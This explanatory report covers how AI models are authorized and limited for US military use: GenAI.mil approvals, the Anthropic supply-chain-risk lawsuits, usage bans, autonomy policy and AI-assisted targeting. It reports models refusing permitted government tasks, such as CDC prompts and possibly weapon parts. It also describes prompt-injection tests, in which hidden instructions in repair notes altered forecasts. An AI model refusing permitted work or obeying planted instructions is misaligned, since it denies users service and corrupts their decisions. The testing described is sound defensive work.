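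Tucker describes some of the work that took up this time. The Department could not put CUI into the commercial product, so engineers built a separate version. A former defense official who had worked on such tests called the preparation "arduous". Staff have to find computing capacity, keep track of users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask of it. While DISA builds the environment, the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get into it or the model could get out of it.

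The 203 days therefore include both construction and review, and the published dates do not show how long each took. They also do not show why the schedule slipped by eight weeks. Possible causes include a security finding, a shortage of computing capacity and an overly optimistic original estimate.

Grok opened on the same day but took longer. Officials had signed an agreement to add it more than eight months earlier, at about the time GenAI.mil launched in December 2025. Both cases involve a supplier's first product on the platform. A new version of a model already running there should take less time, because the separate environment already exists and DISA has examined it.

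According to the Department of War release announcing ChatGPT Mil, the service starts with chat, files, projects and custom versions of the assistant, with "additional features sequenced over time". Starting with fewer features shortens the first review, but someone still has to review the rest before switching them on.

### The 30-day demand

In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Chief Digital and AI Officer to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be available "within 30 days of public release". Courtney estimates that authorization takes three to six times that long, and ChatGPT took nearly seven times that long. The target is a buying criterion and does not oblige officials to authorize a model within 30 days, but officials who take longer will know that the secretary wants them to move faster.

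The memorandum also provides ways to speed up the process, including a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The board could presumably waive a form the Department created, but not the AI security duties Congress included in the defense act for fiscal 2026. Courtney points out that the board handles obstacles one at a time, after they arise. He recommends a standing certification path with several tiers of assurance, so that one service can accept another's model by default.

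A proposal in the U.S. House would create a rapid deployment framework. It would bind authorizing officials only once it became law, so a program office should not build its schedule around it before then.

The best argument for faster approval is that delay has its own risks. The Department of Defense's *Accelerating Secure Software*, a memo to senior leaders, says that "lengthy, outdated" authorization processes hinder continuous delivery, and Stanley warned that models may be obsolete before anyone can use them. If a supplier released a new version every four months and approval took six, users would always be one or two versions behind. With a 30-day approval, they would be one version behind for one month in every four. Old versions may lack fixes for known attacks, and people who find the approved tool poor may paste their work into an unapproved one.

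Hegseth's memorandum goes further, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That is hard to defend as a general rule, because the balance depends on the task. For fuel forecasts, an older model that the planners know well may be more useful than a newer one that nobody has tried on winter data.

Former officials have defended the slower approach. Stempfley, Letteer and Sienkiewicz (2026), in *Stewards of Mission Risk*, call it a "harsh misrepresentation" to treat authorizing officials as a bureaucratic roadblock. All three have held senior security or information posts in the Department, and Letteer was an authorizing official, so they are defending their own profession. They still have a point, because a named official's acceptance of risk is meaningful only if that official can refuse, and a fixed deadline makes refusal harder. The people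 who gain from an early release are also often not the ones a missed flaw would harm. For example, a supplier gets its product onto the platform, but a battalion runs short of fuel because of the flaw.

The 30-day target looks achievable for a new version of a model if the official has already approved the environment it runs in, the office has automated its tests, and the new version needs no new data or tools. The target would leave little time for the work that NSA did on GenAI.mil if the model were being installed for the first time or moved to a Secret network. A program office could meet the target for updates by having everything except the model approved in advance, which would also let testers spend the month on the model.

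### The supply assistant's approval package

The program office might give its authorizing official the following:

- The scope statement, with a diagram of the database, the model, the draft folder and the connections between them
- The ratings for each data set and the reasons for choosing IL5
- The host's provisional authorization, the controls the assistant inherits and the weaknesses the provider has not yet fixed
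- The service agreement, including the rules on logs and spills
- A list of software components and the exact model version
- The assessor's findings on the office's own controls
- The results of the forecast tests, the attack tests and the trial with planners
- A dated plan for fixing what remains, with a name beside each item

Suppose the assessor finds two problems. The office has encrypted all its records with a single key, and 4 of 200 instructions hidden in the notes field of repair records changed a forecast. The official could refuse authorization until the office fixes both, but decides that the planners need the assistant before a winter exercise and authorizes it for twelve months with two conditions.

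> Within 60 days, the program office must encrypt stock, consumption and repair records with separate keys, and show the assessor that it can destroy one key without losing the records encrypted with the others. The assistant may not read the notes field of repair records until the program office has repeated the hidden-instruction tests and the authorizing official has accepted the results.

The condition on keys lets the assistant run with a known weakness for up to 60 days. If someone spilled classified text into the repair records during that time, destroying the key to make the text unreadable would also make a year of stock counts unreadable. The official accepts this risk because the office keeps a copy of the original records elsewhere and can rebuild the database in a day.

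The condition on notes takes effect at once. The office removes the notes column from the assistant's read-only account rather than relying on an instruction to the model to ignore it. The assistant then misses remarks such as "engine out until Friday" and will sometimes forecast fuel for a vehicle that cannot move. Before the exercise, the office has to rerun its accuracy tests without the notes, because the assistant could read them in the earlier tests.

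## Limits on use set by law, contract and supplier

The authorizing official who barred the supply assistant from reading repair notes can lift that condition, but other limits are outside the official's control. Law and military policy restrict what the brigade may do with the assistant, the contract may forbid certain uses, and the supplier may have trained the model to refuse some requests.

| | Law and military policy | Contract terms | Restrictions in the model or service |
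|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A privacy statute | A ban on mass surveillance of Americans | A model trained to refuse help with chemical weapons |
| Who can change it | Congress, the President or the secretary, depending on the rule | Both parties, by agreement | The supplier, often by training a new version |
| Who can see a breach | The people involved, and lawyers or inspectors with access | The Department and its contractors; the supplier only if it has access | The user, and anyone who reads the logs |
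| What happens then | Discipline, prosecution, an order to stop | Negotiation, a claim for breach, an end to the business | The task fails, unless the user finds a way past the refusal |

Suppliers usually put their contract limits in a usage policy, a list of things customers agree not to do. In military work the customer is often a contractor that builds the model into a larger product, so the officer using that product may never have read the policy.

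### Anthropic's restrictions on military use

The fullest public record of how these limits work comes from two lawsuits that Anthropic brought against the Department. The facts below come from one of them, as set out in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California, a federal trial court. Anthropic's commercial service has three layers of protection: the model's training, software that monitors for harmful use and sometimes intervenes, and a usage policy. Since March 2025 the Department has used separate models called Claude Gov, which have much weaker monitoring. The software gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

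The usage policy for the Department was also looser than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either ban.

The second ban would probably not have stopped the brigade's operations section from ranking targets, because a commander would still decide on each strike. The brigade's own scope statement is much stricter.

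Before 2026 the Department did not treat these bans as a security problem. While they were in place, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, approved Claude at IL4 and IL5 in June 2025, and awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million the next month.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

The dispute began in fall 2025, when the Department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the Department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two bans.

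Hegseth then extended the demand to every contract for AI services. His memorandum of 9 January 2026, which also set the 30-day target for new models, told officials to include "any lawful use" language. The clause removes the supplier's say over purposes and leaves the law as the limit. That limit can change without the supplier's consent, because Congress can amend statutes and the secretary can rewrite Department policy. The Department's own lawyers normally make the first judgment about what is lawful, sometimes in classified documents.

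From December to March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Department. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law predated what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Department switch suppliers.

Two episodes made the Department more suspicious. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December that the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a ban. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record connect the question to the capture of Venezuela's president,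 Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding, and before the Department acted, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to that use.

According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it wanted neither of the things the bans covered: mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the two sides disagreed less about the Department's current plans than about who could rule out future ones.

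### From ultimatum to exclusion

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. By Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he said, the Department would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

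Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced he was directing the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also forbade every company doing business with the military from having "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which would have covered even uses of Claude unrelated to military systems.

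The formal determination followed on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. Later that week the Department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Negotiations had not quite stopped. Michael had signed a memorandum on 2 March calling the company an unacceptable threat to national security, but on the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

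### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws, and each provided for a different court to review his decision.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for fiscal 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | The same, plus extracting data or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
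| What it protects | National security systems | A wider class of information technology |
| Reviewing court | Federal trial court, here in California | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

Under both laws, the secretary must also find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

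Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that section 3252 covers covert acts and hacks, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the Department had ignored its own rules, which assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael had instead written the four-page assessment himself while he was negotiating the contract. The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures.

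The Department's reasons also changed during the case. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic then submitted evidence that it could not access, change or switch off a model once the Department had deployed it, and the Department did not rebut this. Michael's next declaration, a week later, dealt only with the risk in future versions.

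The Department conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic. Lin set the ban aside too, but left the Department free to end its own contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in the second case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, said the Department had "ample support" for finding a risk that section 4713 covers. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (as quoted by Bot Mutiny).

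The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Department cannot keep using models "trapped in amber", so it did not need to find that the company had a kill switch. It also accepted that Hegseth could break with the company completely instead of taking the less intrusive measure of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it requires deliberate subversion and deception. In her view, Congress did not mean the statute to cover a contractor that honestly and openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

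Much of the difference between the two results comes from the statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252's narrower definition, so conduct that falls outside that section can still fall under section 4713. The courts also reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed the President's order and the ban on commercial activity, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 law.

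Lin and Katsas disagreed about free speech, and the statutes do not explain why. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for its punishment, citing the passage in Michael's memorandum about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Katsas found no causal link. In the opinion, which Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length, he pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Department kept giving it work and acted only when it refused a contract term.

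The timing does not show whether the Department penalized Anthropic for refusing or for speaking publicly, because Amodei's final refusal was itself a public statement. Katsas has the better evidence that the Department could tolerate Anthropic's opinions, since it had done so for two years. But the official who assessed the risk wrote that publicity made the penalty worse, which gives Lin the stronger case on that point.

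The judges also disagreed about notice. Lin saw no urgency that justified acting before Anthropic could respond. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Department needed to move quickly and held that any error under the statute was harmless. The Department had sent its supporting materials on 19 March, heard Anthropic's objections and rejected them on 3 June.

### What remains in force

The California ruling removed one label, but the section 4713 designation had been in force throughout. Michael was therefore correct when he said in early September that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*). The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted by MeriTalk) against judicial management of military technology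 during an active conflict.

Contractors may not use Claude on work for the Department, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The exact scope of this ban is less clear. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* lists assurances from government lawyers in the California case, including that a contractor could still use Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system. But that assurance concerned the section 3252 designation, which Lin has since set aside, so contractors cannot safely assume that it also applies under section 4713.

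On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, cites what members of Congress said when they wrote the 2018 law to support a narrower reading of it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would take the case because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small number on which to base a forecast.

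CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objects that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA, a technology industry association, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but its concern follows from the majority's reasoning. If motive is irrelevant, another supplier's ordinary safety filter might also count as manipulation when it blocks a lawful request. The secretary would still have to find that excluding the supplier was necessary and that no milder measure would suffice, but the majority did not require much proof of either.

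### Who should decide what a model may be used for

The Department's best argument begins with accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a secretary or cut the budget, but neither voters nor soldiers choose a software company's executives. Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote after the April ruling that "military authority and operational control" belong to the commander in chief and the Department.

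A supplier's restriction may also prevent a commander from using a model when it is most needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority as calling it a "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly during important operations. Suppose a ship's crew uses a model to sort incoming drones from decoys, and the attack grows until people can no longer confirm each shot. If the contract requires the crew to call the supplier for an exception, the drones will arrive before the crew can get one.

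Uncertainty about what a supplier will allow causes problems even when no system shuts down. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the doubt created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer had filed a brief for the Department, but the concern is practical. With eight suppliers, each with its own list of forbidden uses, a staff officer would have to know which model each tool used before planning around it, and might avoid permitted uses to be safe.

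Anthropic's best argument is that it knows what Claude can do and has seen it fail in ways that a customer may not have. Amodei told Michael that the bans came from knowledge of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A manufacturer that knows its helicopter is unstable above a certain weight should say so, and few people would call that a veto over military operations. The comparison is imperfect because an air force can decide to exceed the stated weight in an emergency, while Anthropic wanted a binding promise.

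The argument about surveillance concerns outdated law, not reliability. Many surveillance laws date from a time when analysts' time limited what agencies could do. An agency might lawfully hold travel records, purchased location data and public posts on millions of people, but it could study only a few of them closely. A model that reads everything removes this limit without any change in the law. A contract that permits every lawful use would therefore permit surveillance on a scale that legislators never considered. Congress could close the gap, but it may take years, and Anthropic did not want to supply the tool in the meantime.

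The Department's most alarming fear, that a supplier will switch off its model during a battle, has the weakest evidence. A supplier could do this to a service it runs itself, but nobody showed how Anthropic could do it to a copy on a classified network. There is better evidence for the fear that a model will refuse a task. In 2025, Anthropic's commercial model, not Claude Gov, refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

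The Department can test for such refusals before it deploys a version, though it may miss rare ones. No test would settle the surveillance dispute, but testing Claude on the military task can settle part of the reliability dispute. Anthropic's reason for the weapons ban would weaken if Claude performed well enough, while a bad performance would give the Department its own reason not to use it.

Both courts accepted that the Department does not have to buy from a company whose terms it dislikes. It is harder to say whether the Department may also keep that company out of its contractors' work and leave other suppliers wondering what would happen if they refused.

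### Terms that other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced a classified deal on 27 February, the day the Department broke with Anthropic. In its published account, OpenAI says the contract allows all lawful purposes. Yet OpenAI also lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It relies partly on how it deploys the model to enforce them, saying that the model runs only in the cloud, that OpenAI keeps control of its own safety software, and that employees with security clearances stay involved.

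The weapons clause that OpenAI published is narrower than Anthropic's ban. It forbids the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control, so a use that the Department's policy permits would not breach it. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies in force at signing, so that later changes would not loosen the limit. Outsiders cannot check this claim without the full contract.

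In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the agreed safety layer "safety theater". He was writing about a rival on the day his own company lost the Department's business, so his judgment deserves somewhat less weight. OpenAI's approach has one advantage over Anthropic's, because a filter that OpenAI runs can stop a request, while the monitoring software in Claude Gov could only score it.

OpenAI accepted the contract term and kept technical control, while Anthropic refused the term but had no access to its deployed models. The result is odd under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, because if the risk lies in a supplier's power to deny a function, OpenAI's arrangement arguably gives the supplier more of that power. The Department evidently cares whether the supplier accepts its authority, perhaps more than it cares who holds the technical controls.

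The Department said its May 2026 agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, were for lawful operational use on classified networks. It has not published the contracts, but Hegseth's instruction applies to every contract for AI services, so all eight companies presumably accepted "any lawful use". Some may have negotiated additional terms, as OpenAI did. Without seeing the contracts, outsiders cannot tell whether the same limits apply to all eight.

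As Henderson's dissent explains, any company that replaces Anthropic must accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Even a company that signed willingly would have to consider that risk before objecting to a new use.

### Limits on a network the supplier cannot see

Anthropic cannot read the prompts or change the model's weights once it has handed a model to the Department or its main contractor. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Department and its cloud providers test it before use. Other suppliers' arrangements may differ, but on a closed network a supplier sees only what the contract and the network's operator allow.

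Trained refusals still work there because they are part of the model. They suit requests that look dangerous, such as one for a nerve gas recipe, but they are much less suited to enforcing Anthropic's two bans, because a single prompt rarely reveals its purpose. "Is the vehicle in this picture a tank?" is the same question whether the answer goes to an analyst or directly to a missile launcher. A request to summarize one person's travel looks harmless, but a program might send it ten million times with different names. A model trained to refuse all such requests would be useless for ordinary intelligence work.

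Filters and monitoring software outside the model can detect some of these patterns by counting requests across many users. Whether they enforce the limits depends on who runs them. If the Department controls the filter, it can change the settings or switch the filter off. If a supplier's cleared employees control it, they can block a request or raise an alarm, but secrecy rules may prevent them from telling their own executives why.

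A contractual ban on using a system for a particular purpose is even harder to enforce. The supplier may learn of a breach only from a contractor, a leak or a news report. It can then complain, sue or withhold the next version, but the installed version will keep working. Suing over a classified operation is difficult, and after the September ruling, withholding an update could itself look like a reason to exclude the supplier.

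The people best placed to enforce limits on what a system is used for therefore work for the government. A commander, a military lawyer or an inspector general with the right clearance can read the logs and find out where the output went. But most of them answer, directly or indirectly, to the leaders who may have ordered the use. A contract could reduce this problem by requiring an inspector general to review a sample of the logs each year and tell the supplier, without details, whether the Department had kept to the terms. This would give the supplier some assurance without involving it in any operation.

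For the supply assistant, unwanted refusals are the more likely problem. The assistant forecasts spare parts, and its model might refuse to schedule replacement howitzer barrels because they are weapon parts. The program office should ask the supplier which restrictions it has trained into the model, and include weapon parts and explosive items in the accuracy tests. It should keep the tested version fixed. The contract should require notice before the usage policy changes, so that the office learns of a new restriction before it causes the assistant to omit an artillery battalion from a schedule.

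## Reserving decisions on force to commanders

In the US armed forces, the power to order an attack runs from the President through the secretary of defense to commanders, who may use force only within limits their superiors set. A supplier can train a model to refuse a request, and an authorizing official can keep a system off a network, but neither has this power. AI can weaken this arrangement even if no one formally gives up authority. If software picks the target, estimates the civilian harm and drafts the order, the commander who approves the result may have decided very little.

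The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 directive of the same name. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) still treated the 2023 text as current policy in the summer of 2026, when senators proposed writing its review process into law.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

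Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes a weapon that a person supervises and can stop, if it can select and engage targets without that person's input. Selecting a target means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and guide itself to the one selected. The operator may select a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model. A missile fired at three tanks that an officer has picked out is therefore semi-autonomous, but the same missile is autonomous if the officer sends it to search a valley for any tank of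 a certain model.

The directive leaves out cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions, munitions an operator steers by hand, and any system that is not a weapon. It also binds only the Department. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

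### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must therefore be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for more input. The services must test it against an enemy who adapts, and certify that its operators have had the right training.

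The directive does not define "appropriate". It does not specify how much a person must know about a target, how long before the attack the person must exercise judgment, or whether a person must approve each attack. A commander who chooses the area, the hours and the kind of target could meet the standard without seeing what the weapon hits.

The 2012 directive used the same wording. In its annotated copy of the directive, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, calls the phrase a centerpiece of the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons (CNAS, 2023), so changing it would have had diplomatic consequences. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity.

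A flexible word like "appropriate" is defensible, because a ship's gun shooting at incoming missiles and a bomb aimed at an apartment block call for very different kinds of judgment, and one fixed rule would suit neither. But the Department could have kept that flexibility and still listed what a commander has to consider. Without such a list, an inspector can check whether the off switch works but would struggle to show that anyone's judgment fell below the "appropriate" level.

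### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does not behave as intended, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

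This approval, like the supply assistant's, has a scope. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change beyond what the officials approved. For example, a drone approved for finding warships at sea would need a new review before it could be used to find trucks in a town.

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
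- weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they aim only at objects
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again aiming only at objects
- weapons that apply nonlethal, nonkinetic force to objects, such as jammers

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver covers only the senior review, so the requirements for human judgment, testing and a legal review of the weapon still apply. However, the directive does not set an end date for waivers or require the Department to publish them.

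### Why software that nominates targets falls outside

Suppose the brigade's operations section gets the target-ranking tool it wanted, as a separate system on a Secret network with its own tests and authority to operate. The tool produces a ranked list from intelligence reports, and an officer takes the list to the commander. The tool does not carry or fire weapons, so under the most natural reading of the directive it is not a weapon system and the policy does not apply to it.

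A lawyer could argue that software that lists targets is part of a weapon system. The Department's military dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, people and means of delivery that make it self-sufficient, and a list of targets is certainly related to the bombs. The argument is strong for software built into one missile launcher, since the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly includes finding and ranking targets. It is much weaker for a tool that serves aircraft, artillery and drones, and that would still produce lists if none of them were in use.

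The boundary matters when someone connects the tool to a weapon. If an armed drone attacked whatever was at the top of the list, the combination would be an autonomous weapon and would need two rounds of approval by the Department's most senior officials. If an operator had to click on an entry first, it would be semi-autonomous and exempt from that review. The directive does not specify how long the operator must look, or what evidence they must examine, before that click counts as selecting a target.

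The law of war still governs every attack, however the staff found the target. The Department's AI ethical principles, adopted in February 2020, also apply to the tool. They require well-defined uses, testing within those uses, and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. But the directive does not require a named senior official to approve the tool before it starts proposing people and places to attack.

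British policy is broader. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, covers AI throughout British defense, in offices as well as weapons. It requires each defense organization to name a senior officer responsible for AI, and the level of approval rises with the ethical risk. It would cover a target-ranking tool from the start. But British policy is no more precise about the human role. Its standard for weapons is "context-appropriate human involvement".

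### One target, from nomination to assessment

US forces attack planned targets through a process called deliberate targeting, which can take days or weeks. Dynamic targeting handles targets that appear during an operation and compresses the same checks into minutes or hours. The table shows seven steps of deliberate targeting for an invented target, a farm-equipment warehouse that may hold rocket launchers and stands 150 meters from a row of houses. The people's tasks and the records broadly follow US practice, but the software's tasks are a suggestion, not an official rule.

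| Step | Software may | A person decides | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Search reports and images; propose and rank candidates | Whether an attack would serve the commander's objective | Sources, software version, who nominated it |
| Identification | Match images; show the age of each report; look for contrary evidence | Whether the evidence shows a lawful military target | Evidence for and against; the analyst's name |
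| Estimate of civilian harm | Model blast and debris for different weapons and times | Whether the inputs are true, above all who is nearby | Inputs, method, result and range |
| Legal advice | Find relevant rules and earlier advice | What to advise, and on which conditions | The advice and the facts behind it |
| Approval | Assemble the file; flag missing items | Whether to approve, refuse, delay or restrict the attack | Name, time, and the file as the commander saw it |
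| Strike | Guide the weapon; warn of changes | Whether conditions still hold, and whether to abort | Video, messages, time of release |
| Assessment | Compare images from before and after | What the strike hit, whom it harmed, whether to strike again | Findings and later corrections |

The tool ranks the warehouse third out of 40 candidates because drones have photographed trucks there at night and someone on an intercepted call mentioned "the long ones". An intelligence analyst decides to nominate it. The tool has already influenced that choice by leaving thousands of other buildings off the list, so the analyst should be able to see which buildings narrowly missed the list and why.

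To identify the warehouse, the analyst needs evidence that the tool did not use. If the analyst cites the intercepted call as confirmation, the call counts twice, once in the ranking and once in the check. A drone flight the next night would be better, especially one that could show the trucks carrying fertilizer.

The US method for estimating civilian harm has five levels. The early levels check whether the target is on a list of protected sites and whether civilians are within range of the weapon's effects. Later levels refine the choice of weapon and fuze, and the last estimates casualties. Software is well suited to calculating a weapon's physical effects, but much less suited to determining how many people are nearby. The last census might show 20 people living in a row of houses, although 60 more have since fled there from the next town. Someone has to look for signs that people are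 there, such as laundry, cars and cooking fires.

The military lawyer advises on whether the attack would be lawful but does not approve it. Under the rule of proportionality, the expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Harm and advantage have no common unit, so a program that returned a proportionality score would present a moral judgment as a measurement. A lawyer can still use software to find the rules of engagement that mention storage sites.

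The commander with engagement authority, the power to order this kind of attack, then decides. Here the commander approves a strike with a small bomb, between midnight and 4 a.m., when the road past the warehouse is empty. Those conditions bind the aircrew. When a minibus stops beside the building at 1:20, the crew must hold fire and doesn't need permission to do so.

After the strike, the nomination tool should not grade the result. It would detect a burned warehouse where it had predicted launchers and could easily label the strike a success, though nobody has found any launcher parts. If developers then trained the next version on that label, the error would make the tool more confident that farm buildings hold launchers.

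### What is known about Maven

The Maven Smart System is the best-documented American example of software in this process. It grew out of a 2017 project to find objects in drone video, and it now combines many sources on one map and passes a target nomination from desk to desk. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find targets for more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria on one day that month. Moore said people checked the algorithms' proposals at each step. Central Command had also tried software that recommended weapons and plans of attack, but Moore said it often did worse than people.

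That account puts Maven mainly in the first two rows of the table. The account is nearly three years old and comes from the command that used the system, and Maven has since incorporated commercial language models. Public sources do not show how long officers now look at a nomination or how often they reject one.

The system's main attraction is speed. In 2024 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described exercises in which an Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell came close to the efficiency of a 2003 operation that had used more than 2,000. Many of those 2,000 were presumably copying coordinates between systems, and those jobs don't need to be restored. But some of them could also catch mistakes, and with a hundredth of the staff, there are fewer people who might notice that the coordinates are those of a school.

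Paul Lushenko, a lecturer at George Washington University quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026), says tools like Maven are strong assets for national defense, but considers it imperative to have guidelines on how forces use them and who is accountable for misuse. Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't cover Maven, so those guidelines have to come from elsewhere, mainly from the commanders whose staffs use it.

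### Controls that keep the decision with the commander

Strikes usually need more senior approval when planners expect more civilian harm. A brigade commander might approve strikes likely to harm no civilians, a corps commander those that might harm a few, and the secretary of defense anything worse. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that July that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld had approved every one. Referring a strike upward makes a senior person answer for the decision but does not guarantee a refusal, although planners may drop some attacks rather than ask.

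Using expected deaths to decide who can approve an attack depends on an accurate estimate. If software predicts two deaths where a sound estimate would be 12, the decision goes to an officer who lacks the authority to approve an attack that harmful, and nobody higher up sees it. A separate team should therefore check estimates that fall just below an approval threshold, and the tool that proposed the target should not also produce the estimate.

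Rules of engagement, the orders on when and against whom units may use force, can limit the software's role. A commander could order that no one may treat a machine's detection as identification without a second source. Software can enforce part of this rule by blocking any file that has no second source attached, but a person has to judge whether that source is reliable.

Approving the target and the strike separately also helps. The first approval establishes that, for example, a warehouse holding launchers is a lawful target worth attacking, and the second that attacking it tonight is still right. Two weeks after the first approval, the launchers may be gone and families may be sleeping inside. Someone has to look again if the target approval expires after, say, 72 hours or is suspended when contrary evidence appears.

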